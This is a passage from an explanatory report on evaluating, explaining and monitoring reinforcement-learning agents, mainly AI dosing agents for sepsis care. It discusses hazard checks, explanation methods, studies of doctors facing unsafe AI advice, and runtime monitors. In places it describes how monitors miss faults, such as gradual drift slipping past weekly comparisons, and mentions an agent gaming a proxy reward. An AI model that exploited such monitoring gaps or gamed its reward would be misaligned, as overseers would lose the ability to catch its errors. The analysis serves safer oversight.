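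The Bottom Line also notes that the learning method could choose actions that doctors had never taken in a given situation, without any penalty. Even when both the agent and the doctors started vasopressin for a patient, they did so in the same hour only 14% of the time. Approvers should read the original study for such details, since summaries can mislead them. The review article *Transforming sepsis management* wrongly describes OVISS as a prospective study in real intensive-care units, although nobody had yet used the policy on a patient.

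### What clinical trials can add

Randomised trials avoid hidden confounding because they assign treatment at random, and their results for vasopressin are less encouraging than those of OVISS. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, reports a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) in pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Timing might explain the gap. In an earlier trial of 778 patients, summarised in *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, vasopressin didn't reduce deaths overall, but 28-day mortality among patients with less severe shock was 26.5% with the drug and 35.7% without it.

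A larger trial, VASSPR, tested timing directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two rules. Under one, vasopressin was started when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and under the other, at 0.4. In October 2026, Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported that researchers at Intermountain Health, which runs VASSPR, had found no improvement in survival from giving a septic-shock drug earlier. This is very probably the VASSPR result. It makes the simplest explanation, that earlier is generally better, much less likely, but it doesn't refute OVISS, whose agent picks a different moment for each patient.

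In another observational study, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) followed 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. In-hospital mortality was 31% when doctors followed the protocol and 53% when they didn't. Among the 57 patients treated outside the protocol, those who got vasopressin early had more irregular heart rhythms than those who went without it despite needing high doses of norepinephrine. The study is small, but agreement with the protocol appears to save lives, and so does agreement with an agent that often recommends vasopressin at the low doses where the protocol withholds it. The lower mortality may instead reflect that careful teams are more likely to agree with any sensible rule.

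Some evidence on the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid and more vasopressors is also discouraging. According to a specialist quoted by the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, more patients in one trial died in the group given early vasopressors than in the group given more fluid, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These trials tested rules that people wrote, but trials can also test learned policies. The REINFORCE trial, cited by Kalimouttou and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to personalise messages that encourage people to take their medication. An unhelpful message does little harm, so the agent could safely learn by trying different ones. An agent could not safely experiment with vasopressors in this way. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that most evidence for AI-guided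 fluid treatment in sepsis was still retrospective.

### Looking for specific hazards

Approvers can recognise some dangerous doses without knowing the best one. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, and checked how often each arose in the decisions of doctors and the AI Clinician. In the table, blood pressure is mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury, and central venous pressure is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

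| Hazardous action | Situations in the records | Share in which doctors took the action |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

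The original AI Clinician recommended these actions less often than doctors took them in three of the situations, and there was no significant difference in the third row. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous action. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had taken 21,489 hazardous actions, the original agent recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929. The retrained agent's total is 12% lower than the doctors' but is still 1.9% of all decisions.

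So many hazards remain partly because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the penalty. Survival and death differ by 200 points, so, ignoring discounting, the agent will still choose a hazardous action if it estimates that the action raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. Its estimates are unreliable, so it will sometimes be wrong. A hospital could instead program the software to withhold such a recommendation and call a doctor. An outright ban would go too far, because some of these actions are right for some patients. For example, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. The high rates in the table also suggest that doctors often had reasons missing from the records, including decisions not to treat a dying patient further.

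The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. However, if survival still earned 100 points, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, so these estimates are no more trustworthy than the earlier ones. The hazard counts are more useful because approvers can check them without predicting how patients would have fared. They are also easy to extend, and Festor and colleagues suggest adding hazards such as giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure.

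### From silent running to supervised use

A policy that passes these checks could next run silently in the hospital, receiving live data and recording recommendations that the treating doctors wouldn't see. This can expose faults that are hard to find in old records. The AI Clinician, for instance, learned from some laboratory results as if they were available when staff took the sample, although doctors would have had to wait for them. In a silent run, those results would arrive after the normal wait, and the hospital could see how much the recommendations changed. Staff could also count hazardous recommendations, and independent doctors could review cases where the agent and the treating doctors disagreed, without knowing which dose came from the agent. Since nobody would follow the recommendations, this stage couldn't show whether they help patients.

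Supervised use would come next, with a doctor approving every dose. The hospital could begin with patients who resemble those in the records and with doses close to normal practice, where the evidence is strongest. It should decide beforehand what would make it stop using the agent, such as a certain number of hazardous recommendations in a week. It should also record why doctors reject doses, because their reasons may reveal a variable that the agent lacks. The results will describe the doctor and agent together. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) report experiments on how such advice affects doctors' choices.

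Only then would a randomised trial comparing supervised use of the agent with ordinary care make sense. VASSPR offers a workable design, in which hospitals alternate between the two each month, doctors can depart from the assigned strategy, and an independent board reviews safety every six months. Peltan and colleagues calculated that it would need about 2,050 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. Most hospitals would have to join others to run a trial of that size.

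A successful trial would justify approving the tested version for supervised use in similar patients. It wouldn't justify letting the agent act alone, because the doctors' corrections were part of the treatment being tested. A retrained version should go back at least to silent running, even if it looks almost the same. If it changes only 2% of doses, about a third of patients will receive at least one different dose over 20 steps.

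## Explaining an agent's choices to the people who judge them

A doctor who supervises a dosing agent has to decide whether an unexpected dose is a good idea or a mistake. Designers often try to help by explaining how the agent reached its choice. Such an explanation helps oversight if people who see it accept more sound actions or stop more harmful ones. It can make them feel better informed without improving their decisions.

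Overseers may want to know why the agent chose an action, why it didn't choose a different one, what will happen next, or how the agent behaves in general. "Why" and "why not" are the questions people ask most, according to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each question needs its own method of explanation, and an answer to one can mislead someone who asked another.

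### Why this action?

Feature importance ranks the agent's inputs by how much they influenced its choice. A common method, SHAP, takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. If a model predicts a 10% chance of needing a vasopressor on average and a 60% chance for one patient, SHAP might attribute 30 of the 50 extra points to blood pressure, 15 to lactate and 5 to age. For agents that take images as input, such as those that play video games, the result is usually a heat map of the screen.

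A ranking of inputs by their influence on an agent's action leaves out the reasoning that connects them to the action. Blood pressure would rank first if the agent raised the dose because the pressure was low, but it could also rank first if a programming error made the agent treat low pressure as high.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) describes a way to explain some of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, using a diagram of which variables each action affects and which variables lead to reward. To keep explanations short, each one includes only the first and last links in the chain from action to reward. For a dosing agent, an explanation might include that more vasopressor raises blood pressure and that better kidney function improves survival. The omitted link, from blood pressure to kidney function, could be the one the doctor would dispute.

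### Why not another action?

The simplest way to explain a recommendation is to show the difference between its Q-value and that of the action the doctor prefers. If the recommended dose has a Q-value of 52 and the doctor's preferred dose has a Q-value of 48, the agent estimates that an override would lower the expected return by 4 points. A small gap is worth showing because the doctor then has little to lose by overriding, even if the agent is right. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer hospital records in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* and found that it often gave several treatments similar values.

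A single Q-value gives no insight into the costs and benefits behind it, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) points out. Reward decomposition addresses this. Before training, designers split the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate Q for each part c. In the notation of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022):

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

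People can then compare two actions on each part of the reward. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for a video game in which the agent moved left instead of moving left and firing. The part of the reward linked to a gopher favoured moving left by 0.396, while the part linked to the ground favoured moving left and firing by 0.047, so the gopher accounts for the choice.

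The retrained AI Clinician, which lost 30 points for each hazardous action, shows why the parts can matter more than the total. Suppose it recommends withholding vasopressors from a patient with very low blood pressure:

| Part of the reward | Q if the drug is withheld | Q if the drug is given | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 82 | 48 | +34 |
| Penalty for hazardous actions | −30 | 0 | −30 |
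| Total | 52 | 48 | +4 |

A survival difference of 34, out of a possible 200, means the agent estimates that withholding the drug raises the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points, which a doctor would have good reason to doubt. A doctor who saw only the total could miss this, because the total looks like a close call. The original AI Clinician's reward could not be decomposed this way, since it depended only on survival or death. Designers who want this kind of explanation have to plan for it when they choose the reward.

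### What happens next?

Designers can answer this question by running the policy forward in a world model, which estimates the probability of each next state given the current state and action, Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Repeating this prediction produces a trajectory, such as a patient's likely blood pressure over the next day. Running the simulation once with the agent's dose and once with the doctor's shows where the two plans diverge. In the two-step example, the simulation would show the overseer where the later reward of 6 comes from.

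In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) also trained a model that runs backwards. A user names the action they expected, and the model generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken it. For instance, if a warehouse robot ignores a pallet, the picture might show a pallet of a different colour. The user could then change the pallet, even if they couldn't retrain the robot.

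If hidden confounding in the records has introduced an error into the policy, a world model learned from the same records will contain the same error. Its forecast will then support the policy's recommendation, and the doctor may take this as independent confirmation. The software also has to recalculate the forecast after the doctor overrides the recommendation.

### How does the agent behave in general?

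Nobody can review an agent's behaviour in every state, so designers pick a few states to show. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm picks those where a wrong action would cost the most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of a state's importance:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The algorithm follows the agent through simulated runs and keeps the states with the largest gaps and a few steps around each one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which limits near-copies. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds the separate parts of the reward to such summaries.

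The gap between the best and worst Q-values can be a poor guide to which states an overseer most needs to review. Suppose four treatments have Q-values of 80, 79, 78 and −60 in one state, and 60, 20, 15 and 10 in another. The gaps are 140 and 50, so ranking by gap puts the first state ahead. But the only way to do harm there is to choose an absurd treatment, while in the second state the choice among plausible treatments matters a lot.

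The gap also comes from the agent's own estimates, so if the agent hasn't learned that a state is dangerous, the gap there may be small and the summary will omit it. Approvers should therefore add situations of their own, such as the hazards that doctors defined for the AI Clinician. They can also pick an action, generate states in which the agent gives it a very high Q-value, and check whether the action makes sense in them, a technique described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

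*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that a good agent and a bad one may act alike in the most important states, so it proposes showing people the states in which two agents choose different actions. This would suit a committee that has approved one version of a dosing policy and now has to judge a retrained one.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) looks for summaries with a narrower purpose, which is to help a person decide when to stop an agent. One of its scores measures how well a small model trained only on the summary predicts the agent's actions in other states. A summary that scores well may still confuse a person, so the score is useful for choosing which summaries to test on people.

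### Policies that people can read

Some policies need less explaining because people can follow the rule itself. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blood pressure is below 65. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) notes that people can run such a policy in their heads and check whether a change in the situation would change the action. But a tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 endpoints, so a person can check one decision but would struggle to review the whole tree.

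A short policy can still be hard to read. The AI Clinician's policy is just a table of states and treatments, but a doctor could look up the treatment for state 412 and have little idea which patients that state covers.

Designers can also keep a neural network as the policy and fit a decision tree to its behaviour. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, fitted a tree to an agent's observed states and actions, including states that the tree's mistakes would lead to. For each decision, they extracted the questions and answers that led to the action and had a language model put them into ordinary words. The method needs no access to the network, but the tree can differ from the network, and the language model can add things that aren't in the tree. Even if the tree and the network differ at only 5% of steps, most 20-step treatments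 will probably include at least one mismatch.

### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what determined the agent's action, and persuasive if it makes people more willing to accept the action. Engineers can test faithfulness without asking anyone's opinion by changing an input the explanation ranks as important and checking that the action changes, then changing one it ranks as unimportant and checking that the action stays the same. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanation methods, concentrates on objective measures partly because people favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on their judgments can reward persuasiveness.

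Zhang and colleagues accept that an explanation fitted after the fact may not match the agent's real decision process. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people predict what a pet will do from a rough idea of what it wants. This is reasonable for someone who works alongside a robot, but less reassuring for an overseer, who cares most about the rare cases where the agent does something strange. A simplified account of the agent's usual behaviour is likely to be least accurate in those cases.

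Faithfulness isn't enough either. An accurate explanation of why an agent chose a dangerous dose helps only if the doctor notices what is wrong with the dose, and testing whether doctors notice requires experiments with people.

### What user studies measure

People are poor judges of whether an AI tool has helped them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a study by the evaluator METR in which software developers using the AI tools of the time took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. Tools have improved a great deal since, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust questionnaires.

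Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to test what people can do with an explanation. Participants might predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. Each test has drawbacks. For example, people can sometimes guess the next action without any explanation, and predicting one action out of thousands shows little about whether they understand the agent's long-term plan. Such experiments are also fairly rare. An earlier review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning found that only 16 included user studies of any kind.

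In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 online participants answered 16 questions, four with each type of explanation. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

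| What participants saw | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations that covered future behaviour did better, which makes sense for agents that plan ahead. The forecast led mostly because it helped participants recognise the agent that was trying to lose, whose rewards were the only negative ones. Even with the videos, participants recognised this agent only 45% of the time, and with the heat maps they most often mistook it for one that was eating dots. This is worrying for oversight because agents with the wrong goal are the ones people most need to recognise.

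Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about heat maps, but got only 24% of those 188 right. They also rated the one-sentence descriptions almost as easy to understand as the videos, despite a gap of 24 percentage points in accuracy. The participants weren't experts. Towers and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so their results can be compared with guessing but don't show how much each explanation helped.

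Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 70 people to watch a game agent fail at making coffee, either with or without pictures of what the agent "expected" to see. Participants then had to identify what had gone wrong from 16 possible combinations of objects and events. Those with the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and took no longer. The pictures helped most when someone had moved an essential object. Removing an object that the recipe didn't need also made the agent fail, but only 27% of people with the pictures identified that cause.

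This is good evidence that an explanation can help people find errors, although the task suited the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents in one fixed kitchen, so comparing the picture with the real kitchen nearly revealed the answer. The pictures would be less useful if the kitchen were unchanged and the reward were wrong. People who saw them also reported more trust in the system, even though the agent had gone wrong in all four scenarios they watched.

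Zhang and colleagues tested their tree-based explanations by having 29 people predict the next move of an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model had written from examples of the agent's behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the tree's rules in plain template form. These ratios suggest that people did better with no explanation than with either alternative, so the template was of little use to them even though its wording was closest to the tree.

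Participants could use a good explanation to predict the agent, but they could not recognise a bad one. They showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over the ones written from examples. Some said that an explanation that didn't fit the agent's strategy could still be valid for another agent. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to mark false statements, their marks had no significant relationship to which statements were false.

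Other recent experiments test prediction. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations helped people predict which tasks a team of agents would complete. Some questions were about why a task had failed. *CausalXRL* (2026) randomly assigned people to a control or experimental group and asked them to predict what would happen a few steps later in a strategy game. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared text, audio and no explanation in 38 people, most of them keen gamers. With only 10 to 14 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for an explanation.

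### Doctors and unsafe advice

Game players have little at stake and often little expertise. Researchers at Imperial College London ran a more realistic experiment with 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward, which had a mannequin, a working monitor, patient charts and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. The doctor then saw a dose recommendation on a large screen, could revise the prescription, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose automatically.

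The researchers created the six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. Each came with four types of explanation used for reinforcement learning: the difference in Q-value from other doses, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples. Together, the explanations addressed "why", "why not" and "what next".

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed data from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, but the study was too small to distinguish this rise of about a quarter from chance. The study therefore gives no clear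 evidence that doctors turned to the explanations when the advice looked wrong, but it doesn't show that they ignored them.

The explanations also had little chance to help, because for each patient the doctors saw the same ones whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation; varying the explanations would have required many more groups. An explanation of a real agent's mistake might contain a clue, such as an absurd mortality forecast or a training example that doesn't resemble the patient.

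Doctors rated the explanations as useful, with an average score of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they looked at it. A hospital that chose a display by asking doctors which explanation they liked could easily end up with one they rarely look at.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full group of 38 doctors in the same experiment would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases where doctors didn't stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection.

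The doctors resisted pressure fairly well. Each doctor faced one unsafe case in which the nurse made three scripted attempts to change their mind, and 95% kept to their decision. Two junior doctors accepted an unsafe dose they had at first rejected. Junior doctors also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a junior doctor on a night shift with nobody to call would be a weaker safeguard than these results suggest.

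Doctors who rejected advice were sometimes still influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far doctors moved from their first dose toward the recommended one, as a share of the distance between the two. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor who refuses an extreme dose may therefore still prescribe more than they first intended.

### When unsafe advice is rare

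A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, but a hospital would hardly use an agent that failed so often. Suppose 2% of its advice is unsafe and doctors respond as they did in the mock ward, using the more favourable 92%. Out of 1,000 recommendations:

| Advice | Number | Share rejected | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20 | 92% | 18 |
| Safe | 980 | 29% | 284 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 303 |

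The total is 303 rather than 302 because of rounding. Only about 6% of the rejections are warranted. Using the stricter 83% barely changes the figures, giving 301 rejections, of which 17 are warranted. Counting requests for a senior opinion in both groups would make the balance worse, since doctors asked for one in 36% of safe cases, although many of them had wanted one before they saw the recommendation.

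The 284 unnecessary rejections only waste time if the agent's safe doses are no better than the doctor's own, but patients lose some of the benefit if those doses are better. Suppose following the agent every time would save 50 lives per 1,000 patients and every recommendation contributes equally. Rejecting 29% of the recommendations would then save about 15 fewer lives per 1,000 patients.

The real figures could be better or worse. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and Festor and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. Borderline errors would be harder to spot, as would rare errors after hundreds of good recommendations. However, the doctors knew when they made their decisions that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients, which may have made them more suspicious of safe advice than they would be with a proven system. They also had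 no time pressure and wrote down their own dose before seeing the agent's. That order gives doctors something to compare the advice with, and a hospital could easily copy it.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

To study clinicians' reasoning in more detail, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians, including physicians and advanced practice providers, to think aloud while treating four patients from real hospital records. Each participant treated one patient without AI, one with a plain recommendation, one with a chart of important features and one with a chart of alternative treatments. The recommendations came from the rebuilt AI Clinician, and the researchers chose moments when it disagreed with what clinicians usually did.

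Seven participants ignored the AI throughout, although a few said it had made them doubt themselves. Three either followed it fully or rejected it, depending on how sure they were. Two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The largest group, 12 of the 24, negotiated by taking the advice on fluid but not on vasopressors, changing the amount, or postponing part of the treatment for an hour or two to see how the patient responded.

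Negotiation creates a problem for an agent that plans a sequence of treatments, though it seems sensible for a single patient. The Q-value of a combined treatment applies only if the patient gets both drugs at the recommended doses. A doctor who gives the fluid but delays the vasopressor has chosen a different action, with its own Q-value. The software could display that value if doctors had often made the same choice in the records. Otherwise, the explanation on the screen no longer describes the treatment the patient is getting.

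The feature chart raised participants' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the plain recommendation, but it did not noticeably change their treatment choices. They chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice, with or without an explanation, and in 33% when they didn't. Each percentage is based on 24 decisions, so the difference between 42% and 33% is two decisions. All participants also saw the displays in the same order, so the higher ratings could partly reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

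The chart also showed why the AI Clinician had grouped a patient with certain others, but not why it recommended a treatment, which was what clinicians wanted to know. Sivaraman and colleagues had applied SHAP to the step that assigns a patient to a state, because methods made for reinforcement learning would have required a different training method or an accurate model of how patients change. One participant wondered why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would be a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

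Other objections concerned problems that no explanation could have fixed. Eleven participants wanted to examine the patient first, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The agent had no access to such tests. One participant compared a recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". These comments are useful feedback on the agent's states and actions, and a hospital would lose them if it recorded only whether doctors accepted each dose.

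### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias may have affected one of the two clinicians who always accepted at least some of the AI's advice. After learning that a higher score meant better outcomes, this clinician accepted a treatment without looking for evidence against it. But the score was the agent's estimate, which is subject to all the problems of learning from old records.

Explanations can make automation bias worse. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. The participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. In another study, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations about psychiatric drugs.

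The opposite error is under-reliance, or rejecting good advice. When it comes from a general reluctance to use algorithms, researchers call it algorithm aversion. Nagendran and colleagues consider under-reliance less dangerous in medicine because doctors fall back on the current standard of care. That holds while the agent's benefit is unproven, as it is for the AI Clinician, but would not hold for an agent that had beaten ordinary care in a trial.

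Both errors can occur in the same hospital, or even in the same doctor on different days, so raising or lowering trust across the board will fix one at the expense of the other. An explanation that merely persuades leads doctors to stop fewer good doses but also fewer bad ones. In signal detection terms, it shifts the criterion without improving sensitivity, which was about 1.5 for the doctors in the mock ward. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the researcher Dane Morey argues that since no algorithm is perfect, people and AI together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly. Designers therefore have to test explanations on cases where the agent is wrong.

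Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. The explanations for unsafe advice should come from an agent that actually made the mistake. Each doctor should also follow the same patient through many recommendations. In the mock ward and in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, doctors made one treatment decision per patient, so they could not notice individually acceptable doses adding up to too much.

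## Monitoring an agent in operation

Monitoring means detecting when an agent, its surroundings or its effects have moved outside the range people approved. For example, a hospital that approved a dosing policy for certain patients, measurements and drugs needs to notice when any of these change. A monitor only has to detect that something no longer fits the evidence behind the approval, which it can do without working out the best dose. It can also look for slow drift across many doses.

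*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on robots, treats a runtime monitor as a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns one number, which rises as the run departs from successful ones. An alarm sounds when the number passes a threshold. A lower threshold gives people more time to act but causes more false alarms.

### What a monitor can watch

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can meet unfamiliar conditions. The agent may reach a state that was rare in training, such as a patient with extreme readings. Or the state may look ordinary while the environment responds differently to the agent's actions than it did before, as when a new batch of a drug is weaker. A monitor can detect the first problem by checking each reading against the training records. To detect the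 second, it has to predict the drug's effect and compare the prediction with what happens.

The second problem is much harder in practice. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, introduced nine kinds of fault and tested eight detectors. The first column below shows the chance that the best detector for each fault scored a faulty moment higher than a normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The second column shows the average number of steps before that detector raised an alarm. A value of 334 means it never did.

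| Fault | Faulty moment scored higher | Steps before alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine control | 91.9% | 45 |
| Stronger or weaker response to every action | 92.7% | 297 |
| The same change, arriving gradually | 86.9% | 326 |
| Readings that arrive late | 69.7% | 323 |
| Changed response to the main engine only | 63.6% | 334 |

In a hospital, late readings correspond to slow laboratory results, and a changed response to one action corresponds to a weaker drug. To catch 95% of the moments with late readings, the best detector would also have flagged 85% of normal moments.

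The delays were long because the alarm threshold for the detector that predicts the next state was the highest score it had given in normal operation, and most faults took a long time to exceed that. This detector was the best overall at telling faulty moments from normal ones, but for the third fault in the table, another detector was almost as accurate and raised the alarm after 27 steps. A buyer therefore needs to ask a vendor about alarm times as well as accuracy. Mittag and colleagues also found that one detector's apparent accuracy of 90% fell to 54% when they compared faulty and normal moments from the same point in the flight, because it had mostly measured how long the flight had lasted. A hospital could make the same mistake, since patients on their fifth day differ from patients on their first even when nothing is wrong. These results come from one game and one policy, so the ranking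 of detectors may differ elsewhere.

Uncertainty is another possible signal. Engineers can estimate it by training several models on different samples of the same records and measuring how much their predictions differ. This works best where the records are sparse, but models that share a gap in their data can still make the same wrong prediction. An agent can also use this signal to decide when to ask for help.

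Limits on what the agent may do are easier to monitor, because people can write them down without understanding the policy. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) asked three specialists working on drones and small ground vehicles a list of safety questions. One planned to send alerts when a measurement passes a fixed limit, and to display the smallest distance between drones and whether an agent was stuck. Another had no complete answer on how to detect unfamiliar states. The third specialist's system had no human overseer in deployment apart from the people training it.

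A stuck agent can look steady, so detecting one requires a separate check. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. One looks for erratic changes in the robot's planned movements. The other uses a model that interprets video to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task.

### Watching the reward

A falling reward is the most direct sign that an agent is doing worse, but the plain average can be slow to show it. Take a traffic agent whose daily reward varies a lot at rush hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and very little at night, with a standard deviation of 1. A fault that costs one point in each period is nearly invisible in the daily total, though it would soon stand out at night. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in a test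 based on a weighted sum:

$$s(X) = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

X is the list of rewards, and Σ records how much the rewards at different times normally vary and move together. When the rewards are unrelated, the formula gives more weight to times when the reward is usually steady. In the traffic example, a test on the plain average would need about 25 times as many days to be equally reliable. The test can also raise an alarm before an episode ends.

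Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If a daily test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 97%. Greenberg and Mannor control the false-alarm rate for the whole period by repeatedly resampling old episodes to set their threshold. They assume that the policy is fixed and that people have recorded enough normal episodes. About 300 gave reasonable results in one simulated task.

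Even a perfect test of the reward can miss serious failures. Imagine a worn infusion pump that delivers only 80% of each dose. The agent responds to the patient's low blood pressure by raising the dose by 25%, and both the blood pressure and the reward recover. The fault stays hidden until compensating for it would take more than the agent's maximum dose. A monitor that tracked the mix of actions would show that high doses had become more common. Sicker patients would produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to check the patients and the pump.

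An average can also hide harm to a minority. If a change in an agent's behaviour raises the reward by one point for 95% of patients and lowers it by 19 points for the other 5%, the average reward stays the same. When the reward is a poor proxy, it may rise even as outcomes get worse, as it did for the tutoring agent that set easy problems. Monitors of other agents also need a measure that is not part of the reward, so people have to think about what the reward leaves out.

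### An agent that keeps learning

Monitoring is harder when the policy changes during use, because the baseline for normal behavior may have to change too. If staff compare each week's doses with the previous week's and accept differences of up to 5%, an agent that raises doses by 4% a week will raise them by 48% in ten weeks without triggering an alarm. One way to avoid this is to run a saved copy of the approved policy on the same cases and compare the doses. The comparison also shows whether doses rose because the agent changed or because the patients did.

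The best-documented example of monitoring such an agent is Oralytics, a trial that used reinforcement learning to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. From September 2023 to July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles each used a sensor-equipped toothbrush and a phone app for 70 days. Twice a day, the agent decided whether to send each patient a prompt. Its reward was the quality of the patient's brushing, minus a penalty for prompts that might make later ones less effective. Every Sunday, it used all the data collected so far to update a single policy for all patients.

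Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe how the team divided possible faults into three levels of severity:

| Level | Meaning | Examples in Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants' experience or ruins the data | Far too many or too few prompts; failure to save data |
| Yellow | Stops the agent from learning or personalising | Missing or unreadable brushing data |
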